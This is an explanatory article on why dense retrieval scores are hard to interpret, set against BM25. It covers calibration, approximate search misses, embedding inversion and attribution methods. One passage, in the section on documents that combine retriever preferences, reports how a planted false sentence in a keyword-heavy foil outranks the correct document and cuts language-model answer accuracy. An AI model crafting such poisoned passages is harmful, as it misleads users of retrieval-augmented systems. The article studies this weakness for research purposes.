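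Even after vectors are normalised to unit length, rotating them all together leaves the scores unchanged. Bouhsine sees an advantage in having no privileged direction on the unit sphere, but this is also why the individual coordinates have no inherent meaning.

Even a well-defined cosine is hard to interpret, because the same value can correspond to different degrees of similarity in different encoders. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six popular encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated about a quarter of the 1,379 test pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across encoders.

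Some of this comes from training settings that don't depend on any particular text. Many models divide the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the loss. Tacheny cites the temperature of 0.01 used to train E5, one of the encoders with very high cosines, as an example of a training choice that sets the general level of the scores. A user who sees "similarity 0.85" beside a search result can't tell whether that is high without knowing the model's usual range of scores.

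Tacheny corrects for this by fitting a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines to the human scale. This cut E5's average error from 0.354 to less than 0.02 on new pairs from the same benchmark, but the fit did not carry over to two datasets with different rating instructions. The curve always rises or stays level, so it never reverses the order of two results. A calibrated score is easier to interpret, but like the raw score, it doesn't show why a passage ranked where it did.

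### Skipped neighbours

Comparing one question with every passage in DPR's collection would take about 16 billion multiplications. BM25 avoids most of this work because its inverted index lists the documents that contain each query word. This doesn't work for dense vectors because almost every passage has a nonzero value in almost every coordinate, so dense retrieval needs a different kind of index.

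One common method of approximate nearest neighbour search sorts the passages into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. Suppose there are two clusters in two dimensions, with centres at 0 and 90 degrees. A query at 40 degrees is closer to the first centre, so the software searches only that cluster and finds a passage at 20 degrees, with a cosine of 0.94. A better passage at 50 degrees, with a cosine of 0.98, belongs to the other cluster, so the software never compares it with the query.

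A passage can therefore be missing from the results even though it would have scored higher than the ones that appear, and the list doesn't show this. This problem is much easier to investigate than the others, although investigating it doesn't explain the scores. An engineer who suspects the index skipped a passage can compute its score directly and compare it with the lowest score on the list. Running an exact search on a sample of queries shows how often the index misses something, and searching more clusters reduces the misses but slows retrieval.

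### A new version of the model

When an operator replaces the embedding model, the software has to embed every passage again, because vectors from two different models are not comparable. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) notes this limitation in existing retrieval systems. With the new embeddings, the ranking can change for any query.

Tacheny's six encoders matched human rankings of sentence pairs by similarity about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. Yet two encoders disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases, depending on which encoders were compared. These were different models rather than successive versions of one, and the task was sentence similarity rather than search, so the figures for an upgrade could be higher or lower.

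With BM25, a person can trace a change in ranking to its cause through the arithmetic. In the medical library, for example, changing $k_1$ and $b$ from the usual values to Pyserini's swaps two documents, and the swap can be worked out from the formula. A new embedding model changes millions or billions of parameters at once. Comparing a passage's old and new vectors doesn't explain a change in ranking, because two models whose vectors differ only by a rotation could differ in every coordinate and still rank everything identically. The operator can measure whether the new ranking is better on test queries and list the results that moved, but can't identify a readable cause.

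### Reconstructing the text from its embedding

An embedding contains much of the original text, even if a person can't read it. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Vec2Text to recover a text from its embedding alone. The method makes a first guess, embeds it and compares the result with the target embedding. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats. The method requires only the ability to submit texts to the embedding model and get their embeddings, without access to the model's internals.

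Vec2Text used 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidate texts to recover 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word from the embeddings of GTR, an open model. Its first guesses recovered none. For OpenAI's ada-002 model, the rate of exact recovery was 60.9% at about 32 tokens and 8% at about 81 tokens. Vec2Text also recovered 89% of the full names in short clinical notes to which other researchers had added invented patient names.

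In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the experiments with the published models. They got 94% on the Wikipedia passages, but weaker results than the original on several other kinds of text. The models also did much worse on texts that were longer or shorter than those in their training data.

Later work has extended the approach to newer models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested texts of 60 to 80 characters with only five rounds of correction. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. They suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier, and they warn against applying the figure to medical records. Zhang, Morris and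 Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recovered the main content of texts without training a separate model for each embedding model.

These results matter for privacy, since a company that stores only embeddings may in effect be storing the text. They help much less in explaining scores, because the operator of a search system already has the original text. The retriever also computes a passage's embedding before any question arrives, so a reconstruction of the passage is the same for every question, even though the passage's score changes. For example, the document (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 for the query (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 for the query (0.8, −0.6), and even a perfect reconstruction of the document's text can't explain the difference.

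A search for a patient's name can miss a short clinical note even when the note's embedding contains the name, because the name may have little effect on the score. In the experiments, Vec2Text often recovered the name from the embeddings of such notes, so lost information does not explain some of the missed passages.

Two texts can have a very high cosine similarity and still differ in details that matter to a search. When Vec2Text reconstructed passages of about 81 tokens from their ada-002 embeddings, its best reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.99 with the originals, yet 92% of them were not exact matches. In one clinical note, the surname "Arntson" became "Arpson", a difference that could decide whether the note is the right result for a search on that name.

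### Embedding models built on large language models

DPR's encoders are small by current standards. Many newer embedding models are large language models trained further to produce embeddings. *Xetrieval* includes two of them in its experiments, Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6 billion and with 4 billion parameters. Over seven retrieval benchmarks, the larger one had an average nDCG of 69.2% for the top ten results, compared with 61.7% for gte-base and 61.5% for e5-large, two older encoders with roughly 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. The gap was wider on BRIGHT, the benchmark of questions that take reasoning to answer, where the larger Qwen3 model scored 51.2%, gte-base 37.0% and e5-large 31.5%.

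These models produce a score in almost the same way. Language models that read from left to right often pool by taking the last token's vector, because it is the only one computed from the whole text. The retriever then compares two vectors by dot product or cosine, as before. The rotation argument also applies here, since it concerns only the comparison and not the network that produced the vectors. Approximate search can still skip neighbours, and upgrading the model requires embedding the whole collection again.

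When a language model works as a retriever, it outputs a vector and no text, so an operator cannot ask it why a passage matched a query. The operator could give the query and the passage to a chatbot and ask why they match, and the answer might well be sensible. But that answer would be an explanation after the fact, and it would need testing for faithfulness like any other, even if the chatbot and the retriever came from the same original model.

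## What controlled tests show dense retrievers respond to

A person can read BM25's formula to see what raises a document's score, but with a dense retriever the practical way to find out is to change the text and see how the score changes. Researchers often take two documents that differ in one respect and score both for the same query. If an aspirin leaflet scores higher with its dosage sentence at the top than at the bottom, the sentence's position must be the cause, since the words are the same.

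A result from one pair may not hold for other documents, so researchers repeat the comparison on many pairs and check whether the difference is usually in the same direction.

### Five tests with paired documents

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built their pairs from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which annotators marked facts and the sentences that state them. One fact is that the Italian town of Leonessa is a sister city of Gonesse, in France, and a template turns it into a question about Leonessa's sister city. They kept only facts that a single sentence states in full, so that they could move that sentence, remove it or surround it with other text. Each test used 250 questions.

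| What differs | Document expected to score higher | Document expected to score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with the sentence that gives the answer | Opens with a sentence that names the subject but doesn't give the answer |
| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Same sentence at the end |
| Wording of the name | Subject's short name, as in the question | A longer name for the same subject |
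| Length | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence followed by the rest of the passage |
| Repetition | Answer sentence and two more sentences that name the subject | Answer sentence and two sentences that don't |

The tests covered six retrievers released between 2021 and 2023: two versions of Dragon, Contriever before and after training on the MS MARCO search queries, RetroMAE and COCO-DR. The models gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the answer near the beginning, matched names exactly or repeated them. Repetition had the weakest effect. Most of the models also scored documents higher when they contained the answer, but this often mattered less than length, position or wording. Contriever without the MS MARCO training tended to score documents without the answer higher.

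The results are t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value beyond about ±1.97 is unlikely to be chance. For the wording of names, the t-statistic was 14.37 for the trained Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+. The average preference for the shorter name is therefore very reliable, though it may not hold in every pair. Dividing by the square root of 250 gives average differences of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the longer name scored higher in roughly 15% to 18% of pairs. T-statistics also don't measure how many places a document would move in a real ranking, which depends on how close the other passages' scores are.

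Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that pooling causes the preference for short documents. The encoder has to fit the whole text into one vector, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. This is plausible, but the paired tests measure the preference without testing what causes it.

Some of these preferences are reasonable. For example, most users would prefer the shorter of two passages that contain the same answer. BM25 also rewards exact words, repetition and brevity, and lacks only the preference for early text.

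### A document that combines the preferences

In a harder test, Fayyaz and colleagues compared a document that contained the answer with a foil that lacked it but had several of the features that raise scores. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil contained the title twice, followed by a sentence about the game's mixed reviews. The other document named the publisher, Ubisoft, but in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria.

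The six retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. Two other models in this test also rarely did so. The rate was 7.6% for ColBERT, which keeps an embedding for every token, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, an eight-billion-parameter retriever from 2025, so the problem isn't confined to small or old encoders. But ReasonIR-8B was tested only on the combined test, so its result doesn't show which individual preferences it shares.

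BM25 was not among the eight models, but its formula suggests that it would fail on this example too. Even if both documents were of average length, each title word would score 1.57 times its idf in the foil, where it occurs three times, and 1.00 times its idf in the other document. Over three title words, that puts the foil ahead by 1.71 times a typical word's idf. A match on "published" would reduce that lead by at most one idf, and only if the software reduces "published" and "publisher" to the same stem. The real foil is also much shorter, which widens the gap. So the test is better evidence that dense retrievers can't reliably recognise an answer than that keyword search is better at it.

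The documents are also artificial. Few real pages have a fact about a video game between sentences about a Nigerian town, although a passage cut at a fixed length can contain the end of one topic and the start of another.

The researchers tested how this affects generated answers by giving two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, one document at a time. With the document that contained the answer, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. With the foil, accuracy was about the same as with no document. The researchers then added a false sentence to the foil, for example one naming Electronic Arts as the game's publisher. Five of the six retrievers scored this poisoned document above the correct one in all 250 pairs, and the untrained Contriever did so in all but three. The paper reports that performance with the poisoned document was 34% lower than with no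 document. A RAG system usually gives the generator several passages, though, so these might include the correct document as well as the poisoned one.

A more recent experiment used ordinary documents and found a more sensible response. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, put section headings in front of passages before embedding them. One version used the passage's own headings, and a placebo version used headings from other documents. With bge-large, the larger of their two embedding models, the correct headings scored higher than the placebo on a variant of nDCG, by 0.010 on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on QASPER, a set of readers' questions about research papers. On the research papers, the wrong headings scored lower than no headings (0.109 compared with 0.117). The effects are small, but they depended on the content of the added text,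 not just its presence.

### How far dense rankings depart from keyword rankings

Since dense retrievers reward exact names, one might suspect that they are expensive keyword matchers. Older experiments suggest otherwise.

*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021) compared the rankings of DPR, an early dense retriever, with BM25's using rank-biased overlap. This measures how many results two lists share at each depth, giving the most weight to the top of the list, and ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. DPR's overlap with BM25 was 0.104 on Natural Questions, 0.078 on SQuAD and 0.170 on TriviaQA.

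Another test shuffled the words of each question. BM25 ignores word order, so it still found a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for 62.3% of questions. DPR's figure fell from 77.4% to 69.4%. DPR was therefore using word order, but it kept about half of its lead over BM25 when the words were shuffled. The embedding must capture something useful about the words themselves that BM25's counts don't.

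A dense retriever can also learn to behave much like BM25. Chen and colleagues ran BM25 on 37 million Wikipedia sentences as queries and trained a dense model to reproduce the results. The new model's overlap with BM25 was between 0.45 and 0.51 on the same three datasets, and shuffling the words barely affected it. This model has the same design as DPR and compares vectors in the same way but, unlike DPR, it ranks roughly like a keyword engine, so knowing how a dense retriever computes its score is not enough to tell whether it behaves like BM25.

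In *Are We There Yet?*, Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022) used about 49,000 MS MARCO queries to count how often a dense retriever's top result shared no tokens with the query. Before the language model was trained for search, this happened for 46.5% of queries. Standard training cut this to 0.33%, or 163 queries, and the best training method they tested cut it to 37. Annotators judged the top result relevant for 62% of those 37 queries, even though it shared no tokens with the query.

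These results are compatible with the low overlap between DPR and BM25. Many passages contain at least one word of a query, so two retrievers can choose quite different passages.

The evidence on rare words is mixed. Hofstätter and colleagues found that their best dense retriever beat BM25 even on queries containing words that were essentially absent from its training. But Chen and colleagues found that DPR did worse than BM25 on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named people and things. DPR's top 20 results contained an answer for 56.6% of questions, compared with 70.8% for BM25. The two studies used different models and training. Hofstätter and colleagues also tested their model on the same kind of queries it had trained on, while DPR had not trained on EntityQuestions. An operator can't safely assume either result applies to a new collection.

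### The limits of a single vector

Some failures might come from using one vector per document, regardless of training. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and length one, so that every document is a point on a circle. Four documents, A, B, C and D, are evenly spaced around it in that order. A query pointing between A and B can return only those two, but no query can return only A and C, which are opposite each other, because moving the query closer to one moves it away from the other and towards B or D. With three numbers per embedding, the documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query can return any pair.

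Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Let $n$ be the number of documents and $d$ the number of dimensions. If every set of $k$ documents must be the top result for some query, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the scores of these documents and all others, then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

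The left side is the number of possible sets, and the right side is an upper limit on how many distinct queries fit in the space. With a gap of 0.2, a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 425 for all sets of 100 and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000. Many web search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research embeddings have about 4,096. If no gap is assumed, the number of dimensions needed depends only on $k$, regardless of the collection's size, but the known construction requires numbers of unlimited precision.

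Real users don't ask for every possible set, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary searches fail. To test models, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short texts that each list what a person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, such as apples, and has exactly two relevant texts. The relevant texts all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair in that group.

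BM25 scored nearly perfectly. The single-vector models, including Qwen3 and Gemini embeddings, struggled to place even 20% of the relevant texts in their top 100. In a smaller version with only the 46 texts, BM25 placed 97.8% of the relevant ones in its top two, while the best single-vector model stayed below 60%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all 1,000 queries when given the 46 texts together.

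The dimension limit can't explain these results by itself. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without text or an encoder, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of the 46 documents, while the models they tested had at least 1,024.

In a reply titled *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (October 2026) tried to locate the problem. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the list of correct documents to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors could retrieve more than 95% of the relevant documents, while vectors from real query encoders rarely retrieved more than half. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly after further training but found only 6.8% of the relevant texts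 for new queries. A multi-vector model, which keeps one embedding per token, reached 99.8%.

The ceiling is generous because each query vector is chosen using the correct answers. A suitable vector can exist even when there is no practical way to compute it from the query's words. Still, the result suggests that LIMIT mainly tests whether an encoder can learn to match new words, and offers weak evidence that models run out of dimensions. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of training methods would need an impractical number of steps to find that network.

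Dimensions may matter more on other tasks. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that Weller and colleagues suggested multi-vector models as a way around the limit but did not prove that they avoid it. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) describes a family of ranking tasks for which single vectors must grow exponentially while multi-vector representations stay manageable. On ANDOR, a benchmark based on these tasks, single-vector models did poorly and improved only slightly with further training.

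### Where BM25 fails

BM25's success on LIMIT depends on the queries and texts sharing words. Weller and colleagues replaced each item in a second version of the 46 texts with a synonym, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". This left BM25 with almost no words to match, so its score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the single-vector models. Every model scored lower on this version, and the score of the Qwen3 embedding model fell by 38.9%.

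Both versions of LIMIT are artificial, whereas the questions in QASPER come from actual readers of research papers. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that BM25 put a correct passage first for 22.7% of the QASPER questions. The figure was 36.3% for their Wikipedia questions, but they had removed questions that copied the wording of the answer passage. This measure counts a correct passage in second place as a miss, so vocabulary mismatch doesn't necessarily explain all of the remaining 77.3% on QASPER. The figures also don't show that dense retrieval is better. In the same study, the top 50 dense results for QASPER contained only about 25% to 30% of the marked evidence, which is not a good result, though the measure is different.

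Keyword stuffing, or repeating likely query words to push a page up the rankings, is another weakness. In the medical library, the aspirin leaflet scores 9.53 for "aspirin dosage". A page of average length that contains each word three times beats it with 10.84, even if the rest is an advertisement. The reward for stuffing is limited, since thirty repetitions of each word raise the score only to 14.60 and it can't exceed 15.18. A page containing only "aspirin dosage" also beats the leaflet, with 11.62, if the average document has 300 words.

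Negation also causes trouble. Two notes might be identical except that one lists drugs patients may take with aspirin and the other lists drugs they may *not* take with it. If 9,000 of the library's 10,000 documents contain "not", the word has an idf of only 0.11, compared with 4.60 for "aspirin". For a question about drugs that patients may not take with aspirin, the scores of the safe list and the dangerous one then differ only by the small weight of "not". Many engines discard very common words, in which case the two notes get the same score.

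BM25 handles exclusions even worse. For the query "painkillers without aspirin", every mention of aspirin raises a document's score, even though the user wants to avoid it. The cause is easy to see, and the user can exclude the term with NOT if the engine supports Boolean search.

Testing a dense retriever on the two notes would require scoring both against two questions, one asking what patients may take with aspirin and the other what they may not. The retriever passes if it ranks the right note first for both questions. Random guessing would pass one time in four. A model that ignored "not" would rank the same note first both times, so it would get one question right and always fail the test. If it were tested on only that question, it would look as if it understood the difference. BM25's result can be calculated from its formula without running the test.

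### Diagnosing a missing document

BM25 doesn't return the pharmacist's note on "acetylsalicylic acid dose" for the query "aspirin dosage" because the note contains neither query word. That fully explains the omission, and a person can confirm it by reading the note, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know the note exists.

Suppose a dense retriever ranks a long version of the same note 40th for the same query. The note might be too long, mention the drug too late, or use a name the encoder connects only weakly with "aspirin". To test these possibilities, an engineer can embed three edited copies of the note: one cut to the relevant sentence, one with that sentence moved to the top, and one with "aspirin" in place of "acetylsalicylic acid". Token attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a score, can help the engineer choose which edits to try first.

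If the shortened copy rises to third place, the engineer knows that shortening this note helps for this query, but not why. The deleted sentences may have diluted the embedding, as Fayyaz and colleagues suspect happens in general, or one of them may have moved it in an unhelpful direction. Removing the sentences one at a time could narrow this down, but their separate effects may not sum to the combined effect, because the encoder computes every token's vector from all the others.

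The method that Wikum and colleagues used can also rule out the stored embeddings as the cause. If some query vector would rank the note and the other relevant documents at the top, the query encoder is at fault for not producing such a vector. The engineer then knows which component to retrain, but not what in the query caused the error. After an upgrade to a new embedding model, the engineer has to run all of these experiments again.

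## Explaining a dense score in words

An engineer can learn what a dense retriever responds to by editing a document and scoring it again, but each edit tests only one change to one document. Researchers have also tried to explain the results in words by finding a keyword query that returns the same list, dividing the score among pairs of words, reading an embedding as a list of vocabulary words, and predicting the order of the results from retrieval axioms. All of these methods explain the results after the fact, so their explanations need to be tested for faithfulness.

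### Equivalent queries

In *Explain like I am BM25*, Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023) look for an "equivalent query", the keyword query that makes BM25 return the same results as a neural model. For the question "what is the most popular food in switzerland", the equivalent query was "dish food includ serv switzerland vacherin" for the neural model MonoT5 and "appenzel food german meat neighbor popular" for another neural system (the software cuts words to stems). The two queries include different Swiss cheeses, Vacherin and Appenzeller, so a reader can see that the systems favoured different passages.

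There are too many possible queries to try them all. The search starts with an empty query and uses only words from the neural model's top ten results. At each step, it makes up to 30 new queries by adding or removing a word. It is more likely to add words typical of the top results and to remove uninformative ones. It runs each new query through BM25 and uses rank-biased overlap to compare the top ten results with the neural model's. Then it continues from the best query so far, even if that means going back to an earlier one.

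Llordes and colleagues tested the method on MS MARCO passages with models including ANCE, a dense retriever that uses one vector per passage. BM25's overlap with ANCE rose from 0.10 with the original queries to 0.50 with the equivalent ones, or roughly from two or three shared results in the top ten to six or seven. BM25 also came close to ANCE in quality, as its nDCG for the top ten rose from 0.460 to 0.605, compared with 0.654 for ANCE.

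About a third of ANCE's results therefore remain unexplained. Some of this remainder may come from the search for a matching keyword query rather than from behaviour that goes beyond keywords. A simpler search, which always followed the best new query and never went back, reached an overlap of only 0.22, so a more thorough one might well exceed 0.50. Llordes and colleagues attribute the low overlap on some queries to the limited choice of candidate words. BM25 also ignores word order, so a keyword query can't express a preference that depends on it. The overlap figure doesn't separate these causes.

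Even where the lists match, the words may not explain the dense ranking. Suppose a dense retriever ranks the pharmacist's note first for "aspirin dosage", and the note is the only document in the library that contains the name "Hendricks". BM25 would also rank the note first for the query "Hendricks", although the name had nothing to do with the dense score. Rare words such as "vacherin" could mislead in the same way, because BM25 retrieves the few passages that contain them, whatever made the neural model choose those passages.

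A query can also match a neural ranker's results without explaining their order. For a question about what durable medical equipment consists of, Llordes and colleagues found a five-word query that made BM25 return the same ten passages as MonoT5. They call this an effective explanation, although the two lists ordered the passages very differently, with a rank-biased overlap of only 0.21. The method is also slow for a live search page, taking about six seconds per query on average.

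### Dividing the score among pairs of words

An equivalent query describes a whole list of results, not the score of one document. BM25 gives each word a share of a document's score. A dense score is awkward to divide this way because it multiplies the query's embedding by the document's, so what a query word adds depends on the document.

A toy encoder shows the difficulty. Suppose it gives every token a fixed vector of two numbers and adds the vectors up. In the query, "aspirin" is (1, 0) and "dosage" is (0, 1). In the pharmacist's note, "acetylsalicylic" is (0.9, 0.1), "acid" is (0.2, −0.1) and "dose" is (0, 0.8). The query embedding is then (1, 1), the note's is (1.1, 0.8), and the score is 1.9. The dot products of the individual tokens add up to the same total:

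| | acetylsalicylic | acid | dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| dosage | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Deleting "aspirin" from the query lowers the score by 1.1, and deleting "acetylsalicylic" from the note lowers it by 1.0. If each of the five words gets credit for the drop its deletion causes, the credits add up to 3.8, twice the score, because the credit for each match belongs to a pair of words and this method counts it once for the query word and once for the document word.

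Real encoders aren't this simple, since each token's vector depends on all the others. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, worked out how to build such a table for models that use the same network for both texts. Their method starts from a blank reference text made of padding tokens and changes it into the real text in many small steps. At each step, the software measures how much a small change in each input number would change each number of the embedding. A table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian, and averaging it over all the steps gives an integrated Jacobian, $J$. If $a$ is the input, $r_a$ its blank reference and $e$ the encoder, then by the fundamental theorem of calculus

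$$J_a\,(a - r_a) = e(a) - e(r_a)$$

When the blank text has an embedding of zero, the right side is just the embedding of $a$. The same holds for the second text, $b$, so the score is

$$e(a) \cdot e(b) = \sum_{i,j} (a - r_a)_i\,\bigl(J_a^{\top} J_b\bigr)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of input numbers, one from each text. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table like the one above, and the entries in the table add up to the score. In one example, the table for two sentences about coffee correctly connects "not good" in one with "bad" in the other.

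This exactness requires changing the model. In an ordinary encoder, a blank text doesn't have an embedding of zero, so Möller and colleagues subtract the blank text's embedding from every other embedding. They also replace the cosine with the dot product, since the cosine is undefined for a zero vector. Both changes alter the scores, so they have to train the model further. On a benchmark of sentence similarity, the best adjusted model's cosine correlated at 0.859 with human ratings, compared with 0.876 for its ordinary version. They call this drop modest. But the table explains the dot product, and the adjusted model's dot product reached only 0.826. An operator who wants exact explanations of the scores in use would therefore lose about 0.050 in correlation rather than 0.017.

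A 2024 version of the method works on unmodified models but is only approximate. In the first equation, blank texts with nonzero embeddings make the table sum to the dot product of two shifted embeddings instead of the model's own score. Opitz and colleagues, including Möller, report that the approximate tables correlate well enough with the exact ones. The method needs two backward passes through the network for each dimension of the embedding, or 1,536 passes for a 768-dimensional embedding.

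Even an exact table may be hard to use, because its largest entries don't reliably account for the score. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the largest 5% of the entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative entries often cancel out. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the entries to get a total that reliably came close to the score. If the same held in search, a query of ten tokens and a passage of 100 would need about 780 of their 1,000 pairs. A heatmap of the five strongest matches can leave out most of what decided the score.

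Opitz and colleagues warn that aligning token embeddings is not the same as aligning input words, because the encoder has already mixed context into each embedding. If a heatmap built from the final token vectors connects "aspirin" with "dose", the match may really come from "acetylsalicylic" in the surrounding text. The warning applies most directly to methods that compare final token vectors, such as ColBERT. Attribution can avoid the problem by tracing the score back to the input, but for Möller and colleagues' best model the calculation had not begun to converge there after 2,500 steps. It was accurate with only 50 steps at the ninth layer, where the vectors already contain context. A different model did reach a small error at the input, so the difficulty depends on the network.

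Simpler methods hold the document fixed and divide the score only among the query's words. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) averages each query word's contribution over the top results and treats words with low or negative averages as candidates for rewording. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) adds up the contributions over the top 25 documents. The result is a short summary of the whole query, but it doesn't show what each word matched, and combining documents can hide differences between them. If "dosage" adds 0.5 to one document's score and takes 0.3 from another's, its average contribution is 0.1.

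### Reading an embedding as words

Many dense retrievers began as language models that learned to fill in missing words. The final component of such a model, the language-modelling head, turns a vector into a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary. Training for retrieval doesn't use the head, so developers normally discard it. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) reattached the original head and gave it the embeddings of whole questions and passages. If $v_w$ is the head's vector for the word $w$, and $g$ is a small fixed transformation, the probability of $w$ for an embedding $e$ is proportional to $\exp(v_w \cdot g(e))$. The output for each text is a ranked list of words, which they call a vocabulary projection.

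The lists are often easy to read. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the projection of DPR's question embedding included "justices" and the answer, "nine", though neither word was in the question. Ram and colleagues compare this with query expansion, in which a search engine adds related words to a query. They suggest that DPR uses such words to match passages that the question's own words would miss.

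They also found that the words a question shares with its correct passage tend to rank high in both projections. On Natural Questions, 63% of the shared words were among the top 20 in the question's projection and 53% in the passage's. For BERT, the language model from which DPR was trained, the figures were 16% and 8%. Retrieval training must therefore have moved the embeddings towards the words that questions and passages share, even though the training loss is not defined in terms of words.

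It is surprising that these projections work, because rotating every embedding would ruin them without changing a dense retriever's rankings. The projections depend on the head, which fits the original axes and adds information that the scores lack. DPR's training happened to leave the embeddings close enough to BERT's for the head to remain useful, but this isn't guaranteed for every retriever or every text. One passage described the song "Does He Love You" as a duet by two country singers, yet the top 20 words in its projection were mostly pronouns and other common words, with nothing about duets or country music.

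The main weakness is that the retriever never computes these words. It compares two embeddings directly, and the probabilities in the two lists don't add up to the score. Even if a word ranks high in both lists, we don't know how much of the score depends on it.

Ram and colleagues found that DPR failed to retrieve the right passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?". The word "michael" ranked low in that passage's projection although it was in the title, a problem they call token amnesia. Among questions for which BM25 found a correct passage, DPR tended to fail when the words shared by the question and passage ranked low in the projections. They then tested an intervention. For each word, they computed a vector that makes the head output that word, and they added the vectors of a text's own words to its embedding, giving rare words more weight. The share of EntityQuestions for which DPR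 found an answer in the top 20 rose from 49.7% to 65.4%, still below BM25's 71.4%.

This shows that the projections can lead to a useful repair, but it is weaker evidence that forgotten words caused the failures. Keyword search does well on EntityQuestions, so adding any keyword signal to DPR might help, whatever the cause.

### Fitting retrieval axioms to a ranking

The other methods produce words from the query, the documents or the vocabulary. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, tried to explain rankings with general rules instead. They collected 20 retrieval axioms, including rules about word counts, document length, the distance between query words and similarity of meaning. For every pair of documents, each axiom ranks one higher or does not separate them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns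 to predict from these results which document the neural model ranked higher. Its accuracy on new pairs measures how well the axioms reproduce the ranking, and random guessing gets 0.5.

On MS MARCO, with one forest per query, accuracy was 0.61 and 0.59 for two rankers based on BERT. These models and three older neural rankers reordered the results of a keyword search, so the experiment doesn't cover dense retrievers. Accuracy on the same collection was only 0.64 for BM25, a formula that anyone can read. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the axioms are poor tools for explaining a ranking, rather than that the ranking is opaque.

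Völske and colleagues found that one reason for this is that many axioms apply only under narrow conditions. For example, some require two documents to be nearly equal in length, which was true of about 7% of pairs in their other collection, a set of news and government documents. When they also gave the forest the preferences of other classical formulas, accuracy rose above 99% for the classical models but improved only moderately for the neural models. The neural models therefore seem to respond to something that neither the axioms nor the classical formulas contain. The forest predicted large differences in score fairly well but small ones hardly at all, and small differences often determine a search result's exact rank.

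The most instructive result concerns PL2, a classical formula that counts only exact matches. For documents with very different PL2 scores, two of the most useful axioms were rules that favour words similar in meaning to the query words. Such words don't affect PL2 scores, but they probably tend to occur in documents that also repeat the query words. An explanation of PL2 based on those axioms would therefore be false, even though it would predict the rankings fairly well. Someone using the same method on a neural model would have no formula against which to check the explanation. The random forest is also hard to interpret because it has 128 trees with up to 20 levels each, and only the overall importance of each axiom is easy to extract.

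### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most common test is deletion. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) gives two standard versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the words that the explanation rates highest, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. The paper applies both to language models, but the same calculations work for a retriever's score. Suppose the pharmacist's note scores 0.80. Without its two highest-rated words it scores 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. With only those two words it scores 0.74, so sufficiency is 0.06. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

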